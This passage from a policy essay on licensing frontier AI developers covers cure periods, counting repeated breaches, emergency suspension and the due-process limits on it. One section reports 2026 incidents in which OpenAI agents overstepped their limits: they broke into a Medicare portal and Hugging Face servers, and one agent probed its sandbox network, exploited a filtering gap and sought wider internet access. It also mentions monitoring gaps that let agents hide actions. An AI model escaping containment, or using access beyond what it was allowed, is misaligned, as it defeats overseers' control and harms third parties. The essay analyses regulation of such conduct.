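The developer must therefore expect to pay at least $15 million even if it corrects everything on time. If a license halved penalties for prompt correction, the full penalty would have to be at least $30 million. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 30 days to reach that amount. The calculation leaves out damage to the developer's reputation, and a developer that skipped the test on purpose would also lose its protection under section 558(c). But purpose is hard to prove, so the incentive to skip the test remains.

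Supporters of cure rights reply that the aim of a license is compliance, and that a threatened company prepares its legal defense before it fixes the problem. It may even delay a repair that looks like an admission of fault. A cure period lets both sides resolve in weeks a matter that would take a year or more in court, and the privacy cases give this some support. Companies also speak more freely to a regulator that will not fine them for each problem they mention.

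A license can secure much of that benefit without allowing a free violation. It can provide that a correction is not an admission, so that holders don't delay repairs on legal advice. It can waive the penalty for a technical breach, and for a material breach let correction end the threat of suspension and reduce the fine without canceling it. The largest reduction should go to holders that report the breach before the regulator finds it, since waiving penalties for those who wait for a notice encourages waiting. Daily penalties also help, because a holder that repairs on day 5 then owes much less than one that repairs on day 50.

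### One breach, day by day

In this invented case, the dates combine the FRONTIER Act's steps with the suggestions above. A developer's license requires it to remove a person's access to model weights within 24 hours after they leave. An auditor finds 14 accounts of former staff that should have been closed. Opening the weight store also requires a hardware key, but two of the former staff never returned theirs. Tests have shown that the model can help with serious cyberattacks, so the regulator grades the breach as material.

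| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator serves the notice. The developer must close the accounts within 24 hours and keep all logs, and may not start a new training run |
| 1 | The developer closes the accounts, cancels the two keys and sends proof |
| 5 | The developer contests part of the facts: three of the 14 people had been rehired. The regulator reduces the number to 11 |
| 7 | The developer reports that its logs are complete and show no login from the 11 accounts |
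| 14 | The developer sends its plan. It has found that its personnel system does not tell the security team when contractors leave, and will connect the two by day 30 |
| 21 | The auditor's opinion is that the plan is adequate for contractors but misses staff from employment agencies. The developer adds them |
| 30 | The cure period ends, and the developer reports that the connection works |
| 37 | The auditor tests it with five dummy accounts marked as departed. The system closes four within 24 hours and leaves one open |
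| 39 | The regulator allows one extension to day 47 and keeps the bar on new training runs |
| 47 | The developer has repaired the fault, and a second test closes all five accounts |
| 50 | The regulator closes the notice, lifts the bar and sets a reduced fine |

Strictly, the extension on day 39 came too late, because the developer had not asked for it before day 30. The regulator could excuse the late request because the developer had good reason to believe that the repair worked. If the developer had known about the fifth account and reported success anyway, the report would have been a false statement and would have ended the cure period.

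Under the FRONTIER Act alone, the last deadline would have been for a report to the government on day 30. The auditor's next scheduled assessment might not have come until about day 180. Unless the Commerce Department had ordered an earlier one, the account that was still open on day 37 could have gone unnoticed until then.

If the logs on day 7 had instead shown that one of the former employees had downloaded the weights, the developer would still have had to repair its process, but none of the listed deadlines would have suited a theft. The regulator would have had to send a second notice with the demands that apply to stolen weights, and decide that day whether it could trust the developer to hold its remaining copies.

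## Counting repeated minor breaches

A developer can correct every breach on time and still be badly run. If the developer that missed its March and June tests makes up each one promptly, a regulator that considers each breach separately will only ever ask for correction. A license therefore needs a rule for when several technical breaches together count as a material one.

### How small breaches add up

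The clearest case is a recurring cause, as in the earlier example of a personnel system that did not alert the security team when contractors left. If one leftover contractor account is found in January and another in May, the developer has had one breach that lasted for months.

A minor breach that recurs after correction is more serious than an unrelated new one, because the regulator closed the first notice relying on the developer's evidence that the repair worked. If the fault returns, that evidence was wrong, and the regulator has reason to doubt the developer's other repairs.

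Breaches can also weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose three independent safeguards protect the weights, and each fails to stop 1 attack in 100. An attack then gets past all three 1 time in a million. If a technical breach makes one safeguard ten times weaker, the risk rises to 1 in 100,000. If three technical breaches do the same to all three, it rises to 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the original risk. If the breaches are graded separately, each appears to raise a very small risk only tenfold.

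Unrelated breaches can suggest poor management. A late report, a skipped access review and an outdated emergency contact may all happen because nobody is checking. This is weaker evidence because it reveals little about any particular danger, so it justifies a review of how the developer is run more than a suspension.

Drafters can borrow wording for counting repeated minor breaches from the new federal bank rule. According to a bulletin from the OCC (2026), the rule covers an imprudent practice "alone or together with one or more other practices", so an examiner can combine several weaknesses into one finding.

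### What counts as a repeat

Careful developers also make mistakes. Suppose a license has 60 conditions, an auditor checks each one every month, and a well-run developer has a 1 percent chance of failing each check. On average, it would fail about seven of the year's 720 checks. If the fifth breach of any kind in a year counted as material, more than four in five such developers would be in material breach.

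Counting breaches of each condition separately works much better. This developer has about a 31 percent chance of breaching at least one of its 60 conditions twice in a year, and about a 1 percent chance of breaching one three times. A third breach of the same condition within a year is therefore good evidence of something other than bad luck.

Counting repeat breaches by license condition misses the pattern when one careless team breaches three conditions once each, and suggests a false one when a single condition fails for three unrelated reasons. Counting by cause solves both problems, but it gives the developer a reason to describe each cause as narrowly as possible. A regulator can limit this by asking, as the NRC does for low-level violations, whether better correction of the first violation would have prevented the second.

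The drafter also has to decide how far back to count breaches. The OCC uses three years for repeat findings, but an AI developer may replace its models several times in that time. One year may be too short, because an auditor who visits every six months might make only two visits, too few to show a pattern. Two years is a reasonable compromise. The period should run from the day someone discovers a breach. Otherwise, a developer could keep a breach out of the count by failing to notice it until the period had passed.

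The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a violation separately. This suits fines, but if the regulator used the same rule to decide when to escalate, one access review that was nine days late would count as nine breaches. Similarly, if it counted each affected model separately, one wrong setting in software shared by six models would count as six breaches. The regulator should count one breach for each cause, and consider the duration and the number of affected models when grading it. A missed correction deadline should count as a new breach, because the developer has already had a second chance to comply.

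Taken together, these choices suggest the following rule, under which technical breaches become material together if any of these is true:

- Three breaches have the same cause within two years.
- A fault returns after the developer has reported it fixed.
- Breaches open at the same time leave no safeguard fully working.

### The OCC's policy on persistent weaknesses

The limits that the OCC could place on banks with persistent weaknesses came from a written policy on accumulated failures. Under that part of the OCC manual, in force from May 2023 to August 2026, a bank could qualify in three ways:

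- Its overall rating or its management rating was 3 or worse for more than three years, or examiners judged at least three areas of its risk management weak or insufficient for that long.
- It failed to carry out all the corrective actions in a formal enforcement action on time.
- It had several enforcement actions against it, new or outstanding, within three years.

The policy created a presumption that the OCC would take further and increasingly severe action against banks whose weaknesses continued or recurred. Besides the limits described earlier, the OCC could require a bank to hold more capital, invest in the failing parts of its operations, or have its board oversee a plan for the whole bank. It reserved forced sales and market exits for banks that still did not improve. It could also act against individuals who had contributed to the weaknesses.

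The OCC dropped the policy as part of what Comptroller Jonathan Gould called, in a news release, a return to "risk-based supervision" (OCC, 2026). Its new manual has no presumption of increasingly severe action, and under it, a history of correcting problems is a reason not to escalate.

One part of the new manual would still suit AI. The OCC can send a notice of deficiency to a bank with "serious, systemic, or repeat" weaknesses in information security, even if the weaknesses are unlikely to cause material financial harm. The bank must then submit a plan. If it doesn't submit or follow one, the OCC can issue an order without the bank's consent. An AI license could use the same procedure for recurring faults in access control.

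A license should avoid a gap in the deleted policy, whose tests counted ratings and enforcement actions but counted smaller findings only if they had already led to a rating or an enforcement action. Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, would probably have met none of these tests on the day it failed.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, the bank and its parent company had 31 open supervisory findings, not counting four on consumer compliance. According to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, this was about three times as many as its peers. Twelve of the 31 were matters requiring immediate attention, the more urgent kind. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its review that when supervisors identified weaknesses, they did not do enough to get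 them fixed.

Counting open findings could have alerted supervisors sixteen months before the bank failed. At least 15 of the 31 findings on the Federal Reserve's list were already open on November 2, 2021, when the bank's overall rating was still "satisfactory" and its rating for liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, was "strong". In a likely repeat, supervisors issued a finding on identity and access management in June 2020 and four more on the same subject in October 2022, while the first was still open.

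Supervisors came close to taking stronger action several times. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an informal agreement on its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. That autumn a new supervisory team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but held back because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before.

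Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the downgrade on August 17, 2022 created a presumption in favor of an informal agreement. The agreement was still in draft when the bank failed 205 days later. Several offices had to review it, and they had waited to see whether further examinations would add to it.

The review gives several reasons for the delays. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and a sense that supervisors now had to prove more before acting. When the bank grew past $100 billion in assets, it also moved to a different team without a handover plan, and a pause in examinations during the pandemic made this worse. The review says it is difficult to judge how much the change in policy mattered. Much of the evidence comes from interviews, and Michael Barr, who led the review, was judging a policy that began under his predecessor.

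Critics doubt that enforcing the same findings more forcefully would have saved the bank. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compares this style of supervision to management consulting and says that examiners needed to focus on the core risks that led to the failure. The list partly supports that view. Only seven of the 31 findings mainly concerned liquidity or interest rate risk, and the one on interest rate models came less than four months before the bank failed. A high count would have shown that the bank could not fix its problems, but it would not have identified the problem that would ruin it.

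An AI regulator could therefore use a count of breaches to force a decision, but should choose the sanction based on the danger. The decision needs a deadline, which the presumption in this case lacked. When a developer reaches the threshold, the regulator could have 30 days either to impose a restriction or to sign a record of why it has not.

### Harrington's model

Inspections can also depend on a developer's record. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why firms complied with US Environmental Protection Agency rules much of the time. According to the economics paper *Regulatory dealing*, they did so even though the agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying.

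In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. Inspectors rarely visit the ordinary group. If they catch a firm there in breach, it moves to a strict group with more frequent inspections and, in the full model, higher fines. The threat of this move deters breaches in addition to the fine. A firm can return to the ordinary group once an inspection finds that it complies.

A simplified version with the same fine in both groups needs six quantities:

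- *c* is the cost of complying for a year.
- *F* is the fine for a breach.
- *a* is the yearly chance of inspection in the ordinary group.
- *b* is the yearly chance of inspection in the strict group.
- *d* is the value today of a dollar next year.
- *D* is the extra cost, over time, of being in the strict group.

A firm that looks only at its costs will breach in the ordinary group if:

*c* > *a* × (*F* + *d* × *D*)

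It will comply in the strict group if:

*c* < *b* × (*F* + *d* × *D*)

The bracket contains what an inspection costs a firm in breach. In the ordinary group, that is the fine plus the move to the strict group. In the strict group, it is the fine plus the lost chance to leave. If both conditions hold, the extra cost of the strict group is:

*D* = (*c* − *a* × *F*) ÷ (1 − *d* + *d* × (*a* + *b*))

The top line is the one-year difference between the two groups, since the firm pays to comply in one and risks a fine in the other. The bottom line reflects how long that difference is likely to last.

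Suppose a required test costs $5 million a year and the maximum fine is $8 million. The regulator inspects 10 percent of firms in the ordinary group each year and 50 percent in the strict group, and *d* is 0.9. Then *D* is 4.2 ÷ 0.64, or about $6.6 million, and the bracket comes to about $13.9 million. In the ordinary group, a breach costs the firm an expected $1.4 million, so it skips the test. In the strict group, a breach costs an expected $7 million, so it runs the test. The fine alone would not be enough in the strict group, because the expected fine is only $4 million, which is less than the cost of the test.

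The firm spends *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of its time, or one year in six, in the strict group and receives an average of one inspection every six years. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly, the expected fine would be about $1.3 million a year and the firm would never comply.

But the firm still breaches in five years out of six. That may be acceptable for pollution, where the regulator cares about the yearly total, but not for the protection of model weights. For the firm to comply in the ordinary group, the expected fine alone has to cover the cost of complying. With a 10 percent chance of inspection, that requires a fine of $50 million.

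The regulator could also make the strict group harder to leave. If a firm that passes an inspection has only a 50 percent chance of release, it spends 29 percent of its time in the strict group instead of 17 percent. But if the chance of release falls below about 13 percent, the firm stops complying in the strict group too, because it has too little to gain.

Tests only partly support the model. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which the researchers could explain by assuming that people make mistakes when working out their best choice. A regulator should therefore not rely on a fine set just above the calculated threshold.

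Other work questions the design or the explanation. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a regulator needs fewer inspections if it moves firms into the strict group at random and releases them only after a clean inspection. That would be hard to defend if firms in the strict group faced license restrictions, because a developer could lose part of its permission at random. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, that the agency tolerates some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), who studied paper mills, note that researchers outside economics explain the same behavior by social norms and corporate culture.

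Only a handful of developers build frontier AI, so a regulator could inspect all of them often. The strict group would then be useful mainly for closer supervision, such as a resident inspector or monthly evidence instead of a yearly audit.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more gradual system in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, with sanctions arranged in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and, at the top, revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a firm does not cooperate and moves back down when it does. Persuasion works because the firm knows the regulator can escalate, up to revoking its license.

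*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* sets out when cooperation works better than strict punishment. Among other things, the agency has to forgive firms that return to compliance, and firms have to care enough about future dealings with it to give up a quick gain. A frontier developer would certainly deal with its regulator again, but it may value the quick gain more than those future dealings if it believes that a few months' lead over its rivals will decide the market.

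The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue that climbing the pyramid step by step may be unsuitable where the risk is catastrophic. A developer that leaves model weights exposed should not receive a warning letter first. There is also evidence against the lower steps. In a study of water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other firms took notice, but they detected no effect from sanctions without a fine. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank also suggests that findings alone may not be enough, since the bank received 54 from 2019 onward and no enforcement action followed.

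The pyramid is still a sensible order for technical breaches, provided that the license specifies when the regulator must move to a stronger sanction. The license could set this by the number of breaches. The regulator could require correction on the first breach, add a fine on the second, and, on a third with the same cause, treat the breaches as material and restrict the work.

### OpenAI's agents from June to September 2026

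OpenAI held no license in 2026, but its disclosed incidents are a useful test of the counting rule. An OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June, and others took over an internal software service and then entered Hugging Face's servers in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on August 18, described work to secure its research environments, monitor its models' written reasoning more widely and advance alignment research.

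On September 20 an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network limits. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent tested the network, found a gap in the filtering and used it to question a public chatbot. After confirming that this worked, it sent 18 more questions, and in four of them it asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

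The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

On its own, this is probably a technical breach. The agent is not known to have damaged anyone's system, the exposure lasted hours, and the alert worked. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) also describes it as less severe than the earlier incidents. Whether it becomes a material breach depends on what counts as the same cause.

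| Definition of the same cause | Earlier breaches that count | Grade for September 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The same technical flaw | None, since the July agents used a different route | Technical |
| The same safeguard failed | The internal service and Hugging Face in July | Material, because the correction failed |
| The same behavior by an agent | The July incidents, the Medicare portal and many smaller cases | Material |

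The narrowest definition of a repeat breach is too lenient, because a developer could close one gap after another and never have a repeat, even while its agents kept finding new gaps.

A definition based on behavior is too broad, because similar actions can have different causes. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the institute said its own unclear instructions on internet access may have contributed. IT Brief New Zealand describes minor cases where an internal model went beyond its task, including one where it tried to reach other employees' computing resources without a good reason. If all of these counted, the total would mostly measure how often OpenAI used agents.

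Counting by safeguard is the best of the three methods. The license would treat the isolation of agents during training and testing as one safeguard, however an agent gets around it. The NRC's question supports this choice. During the pause after September 20, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws the company had not known about. A similar exercise in August would probably have found some of those flaws, although nobody can say whether it would have found this one.

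The response was also slow in both incidents. In July the test continued after alerts came, and in September the automatic stop failed. OpenAI could fairly answer that the September delay lasted hours rather than weeks, and that the August measures were new and perhaps unfinished. But if a regulator had allowed the default 30 days from August 18, that period would have ended on September 17, three days before the September breach.

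Under the narrow definition, OpenAI would only have had to close the gap. Under the definition by safeguard, the regulator would have restricted the use of agents until someone had verified the repair. OpenAI did more than either would have required, pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and deciding never to resume training the model involved. So the choice of definition would have made little difference to whether work stopped.

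A license could have kept OpenAI from restarting training on its own by requiring an outside check first. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and disclosed this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research had reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

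### Whether counting discourages self-reporting

If every reported breach brings a developer closer to a sanction, the developer has a reason to report fewer breaches and to look for fewer. American companies raised a similar concern in the 1990s, fearing that honest environmental audits would become evidence against them. After July, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. If each of those notices counted as a breach, OpenAI would look far worse than a developer that had never checked.

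Counting breaches by cause removes most of the disincentive to report them, because a hundred notices about one failed safeguard count once. The rest depends on how the license treats a breach that the developer hides. Suppose three counts make a group of breaches material, and a hidden breach has a 20 percent chance of coming to light. The license already treats knowingly withholding a report as material, so discovery is equivalent to three counts, and hiding the breach carries an expected 0.6 counts. The developer therefore does better to hide the breach if reporting it adds a full count, but to report it if that adds only half a count.

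With the half count, a developer benefits from hiding a breach only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. The chance may well be lower for an incident inside the developer's own network. Random checks of test records by an auditor would raise the chance of discovery and would also catch a developer that avoids looking for breaches.

A fault that returns after a reported repair should count in full, whoever finds it. If the license ignored self-reported breaches completely, a developer could report the same fault every month without consequence. The NRC is more lenient, since a repeated low-level violation normally loses its non-cited status only if the agency's own staff discovered it. That leniency is easier to justify at a reactor, where resident inspectors see much of what the operator sees.

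## Suspending before the developer has had a chance to correct

Notice and a cure period make sense only when the public can bear the risk while the developer fixes the breach. When it cannot, the regulator needs an emergency order, which Section 558(c) allows if the breach is willful or the public interest requires it. The Constitution still requires a hearing soon enough to be useful.

### Grounds for acting first

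Imminent danger is the strongest ground for immediate suspension. The regulator has to judge whether the harm could happen before the developer finishes correcting the breach, which is separate from how severe the harm would be. The regulator has time to issue a correction notice if a model could help design a weapon but nobody outside the company can use it for two months, but not if the model's weights are on an open server.

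Even an urgent case usually leaves time for a telephone call. Assume, as before, that the harm would cost $100 billion and that halting a training run costs $10 million a day. If the daily probability of harm is 1 in 5,000, delaying the halt by four hours to make the call costs the public an expected $3.3 million, while a mistaken five-day halt costs $50 million. The call is worth making if there is more than about a 1 in 15 chance that the developer can show the regulator has the facts wrong, for example because the server held only a dummy file. The regulator should skip the call if it has reason to think the developer would use the four hours to delete logs or move a copy of the model.

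Willfulness is a weaker ground than section 558(c) suggests for suspending a license before the developer has had a chance to correct the breach. A developer that knowingly broke a condition has already had a chance to comply and has little claim to another. But a willful breach can be harmless, such as when a manager deliberately sends a form late, and stopping the work would then protect nobody. In an emergency, willfulness matters mainly because the regulator cannot rely on the developer's promise to fix the problem.

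When a breach cannot be undone, there is no reason to give the developer a cure period, but that alone does not justify a suspension. If a thief has copied a model's weights, for example, the thief will still have them after the regulator suspends the developer's service. The regulator should act immediately only to prevent further harm, such as the theft of the next model through the same security flaw.

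### The NRC's immediately effective orders

Under a long-standing rule, section 2.202 of its procedural regulations, the NRC can normally modify, suspend or revoke a license only after the holder has had time to answer and ask for a hearing. But it can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this or that the violation was willful, and it must give its reasons.

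The license holder can then ask for a hearing on the whole order, and can separately ask the presiding officer to set aside its immediate effect. For the second request, it must argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence. Adequate evidence is a modest standard, close to probable cause. It requires trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the charges are true and the order is needed. The order stays in force while the presiding officer decides.

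The agency used this kind of order at the Peach Bottom plant on March 31, 1987, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The danger was that nobody could rely on the staff to respond if a pump failed, though none had. One of the two reactors was running, and the NRC ordered the company to shut it down and keep both closed until the agency had approved a plan for better management. Neither reactor ran again until 1989.

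That order is a useful precedent for AI, where the problem may also be a developer's conduct rather than a measurable fault. It also shows that a company can take two years to meet a condition for lifting an order when the condition depends on changing how the company is run. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the staff had a specific physical danger in mind and the agency still chose to wait.

### Hearings after a suspension

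The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats many licenses as property once an agency has granted them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it set out how to decide what process is due. George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits. Officials concluded from medical reports that he could work again, wrote to him with their reasons, let him reply in writing, and stopped the payments without a hearing. The Court upheld this after weighing:

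- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the procedure would produce a mistake, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure

Eldridge could still have a full hearing after his benefits were cut, and collect back payments if he won. A developer that wins its hearing after three weeks offline probably gets nothing for the lost weeks, because the federal government is largely immune from damages for such decisions. A mistaken suspension is therefore harder to repair than a mistaken cut in benefits, which is a reason to hold the hearing sooner.

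In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended the license of John Barchi, a harness racing trainer, for 15 days after a test found a stimulant in a horse he trained. The Supreme Court accepted that they could do so before a hearing, because an expert had tested the horse and the state had a strong interest in honest racing. But it held the suspension unconstitutional because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward. The racing board could also take up to 30 days after a hearing to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole penalty before anyone ruled on whether he deserved it.

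The Court was more lenient in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for making false statements to the FDIC, and the agency suspended him from banking without a hearing. The law gave the FDIC up to 90 days to reach a decision, 30 to begin a hearing and 60 more to rule. The Court unanimously upheld this procedure, partly because an independent body, the grand jury, had already found probable cause. It also said that whether a delay is too long depends on the harm it does, the government's reason for it, and the likelihood that the first decision was wrong.

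The closest match to an AI emergency order is in a coal-mining case, *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The Supreme Court upheld federal inspectors' power, under a 1977 law, to stop work at a surface mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. The law defined the danger fairly specifically and gave mine owners quick remedies. The Interior Department had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and an order to stop mining expired after 30 days unless the department had held a hearing near the site.

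In each of these cases except the mining one, something outside the regulator's own opinion supported the first decision: a doctor's report, a laboratory test, or an indictment. An AI regulator could use an auditor's written finding, a server log, or the result of a test it had published in advance. A regulator acting only on its own reading of a disputed evaluation should expect a court to want a hearing much sooner.

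### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which has the most complete procedure of any pending bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use.

To suspend a license before the developer has had a chance to correct a breach, the Secretary has to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and put the facts and reasons in writing. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the harm to be years away. The sponsors probably meant harm that is close. A license could avoid the doubt by defining a risk as imminent if the harm could occur before the developer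 could complete a correction.

If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment using them before making the finding. Otherwise, no assessment is required. The Secretary also has to consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security, but can act without that official's agreement.

The usual first step would be a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem and be heard. If the imminence of the risk "forecloses" this, the Secretary must explain why in writing and serve the explanation with the order. The developer must still get a chance to correct the problem promptly after the order, although the Secretary does not need to identify a suitable correction before acting.

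Offering the chance to correct after suspension is sensible, because a developer whose models are already off still needs to know what would allow them to be turned back on. But the bill sets no minimum length for that chance, so an hour might be enough. A developer that caused the danger deliberately has the same right to notice as one that caused it by mistake.

The suspension order takes effect when it is served. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, which could include a cloud company that keeps hosting the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on the model's outputs. Without that rule, a developer could fine-tune a suspended model slightly and release it under another name. The order would do little about weights that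 strangers have already downloaded, since it does not bind people who are not acting with the developer.

The developer has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the application to decide. The department must give the developer the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, the same words the NRC's rule uses. But the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, so the department may be judging its own order.

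The table counts from the day the developer receives a provisional order.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy, if the Secretary issued and served the order on the same day |
| 10 | Last day to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision if the developer applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
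| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer that applies early shortens the schedule, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer applies on day 1 and gets a decision on day 31, the order ends on day 38 at the latest unless a final order replaces it. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. So if the department misses its 30-day deadline and day 45 passes, the order lapses and the department cannot replace it on the same facts.

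A final order needs the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts. The government therefore has to keep proving its case to extend the order, whereas under the Wells Fargo cap the burden of proof was on the bank.

The Secretary has to rescind the order, wholly or in part, if the developer meets the criteria stated in it or if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify who has to prove this when a developer applies to have the order lifted. An AI license could require the regulator to justify the order and the developer to prove that it has fixed the problem, since the developer holds the evidence about its own systems.

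A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, or lifted it on day 40, the developer might never get a judge to review it. Some courts would probably find that hard to accept for a product with millions of users. One fix would be to let the Secretary act alone for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for any longer suspension.

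The civil penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million a day. A model that earns more than $3.65 billion a year would bring in more than the maximum penalty, so the stronger threats are a court injunction and the criminal penalty for willful violations, up to 10 years in prison.

### The gap below an emergency

The Secretary could not use section 8 for a serious problem that falls short of a catastrophe. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that under the bill the government can "see a lot, but still only act on large events", and notes that most of the incidents developers would have to report need not involve any harm. If an outsider gained access to a model's weights, the department would hear within 72 hours, but it could order a halt only if it found a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

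Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools "to act upstream", so that the government could push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Licensing would meet much of this need, because the regulator could restrict a developer's work for a material breach without having to forecast a disaster.

Another clause of section 8 makes that section the only way any federal official, including the President, can restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorizes the restriction and expressly refers to section 8. A licensing law that simply allowed "emergency suspension" would not authorize suspension on that ground. The clause would not affect suspension for a breach on other grounds.

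The rewrite that Trahan outlined in November does not resolve these points. According to Lau and colleagues, it would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Those changes would not affect the emergency power, and the July text remains the one to analyze until a new bill appears.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, but only after the department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. In a covered incident, a model's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage, or a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid an action from monitoring, or pursued a goal nobody had given it.

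| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred |
| Chance to correct before the order | Yes, unless imminence forecloses it | None |
| Time to ask for review | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Time for the agency to decide | 30 days | 5 days, and silence counts as refusal |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |
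| Conditions for lifting | Stated in the order | None required |
| Maximum daily civil penalty | $10 million | $20 million |

The faster review gives developers fewer procedural protections, though it looks better for them. The department would not have to hold a hearing, show its evidence or even answer the developer. A developer could go straight to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the bill does not require that court to rule quickly. *Barry v. Barchi* suggests that this arrangement would be open to challenge, particularly because an order with no end date could stay in force until review came too late to help the developer.

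The trigger would technically cover a model that concealed one trivial action from its monitors, and only the requirement that the response be "proportionate" would protect the developer. It would not cover a person who stole a copy of the weights, because the definition includes a model that gains access to its own weights but not a person who does. The department also could not act on a danger before anything had happened.

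Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might also miss the incident that prompted it. The bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could answer that red-teaming in the bill means testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI no longer controlled the environment by July 11. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million the year before from the technology in question, and an unreleased model earns nothing.

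Two parts of the bill are worth copying. First, after an order, the developer must preserve the weights and usage records, so it can't destroy evidence while it complies, and the department must verify compliance by audit or inspection. Second, the bill forgives a trivial violation or technical defect that the developer corrects within 30 days of discovery. None of the other proposals treats technical breaches separately as clearly. Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wants a vote before this Congress ends.

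### Leaving the decision to a judge

Anthropic's draft bill would give the power to halt a model to a judge instead of officials. The News International reports that the Commerce Department would have to go to the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and that the draft bars every other department, agency or officer from doing so. Independent evaluators from a Commerce registry could test the developers' models, and would have 72 hours to tell the department of any imminent threat they found. The FRONTIER Act sets the same 72-hour deadline for referrals by its licensed auditors.

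Having a judge approve the suspension beforehand removes most of the constitutional problem, since a neutral person has looked at the evidence before the developer loses anything. It can also be quick. Federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and can do so without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once by the same period for good cause.

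A court can quickly understand that a server is open to the internet, but it may struggle with a claim that a model's test scores imply a dangerous ability, especially if the strongest evidence is classified or experts disagree. Commerce would have to prepare a case good enough for court during the hours when speed matters most, and a judge who feels unsure may prefer to wait. The NRC drafted an order in 2001 but did not issue it, which suggests that even engineers can strongly prefer to wait.

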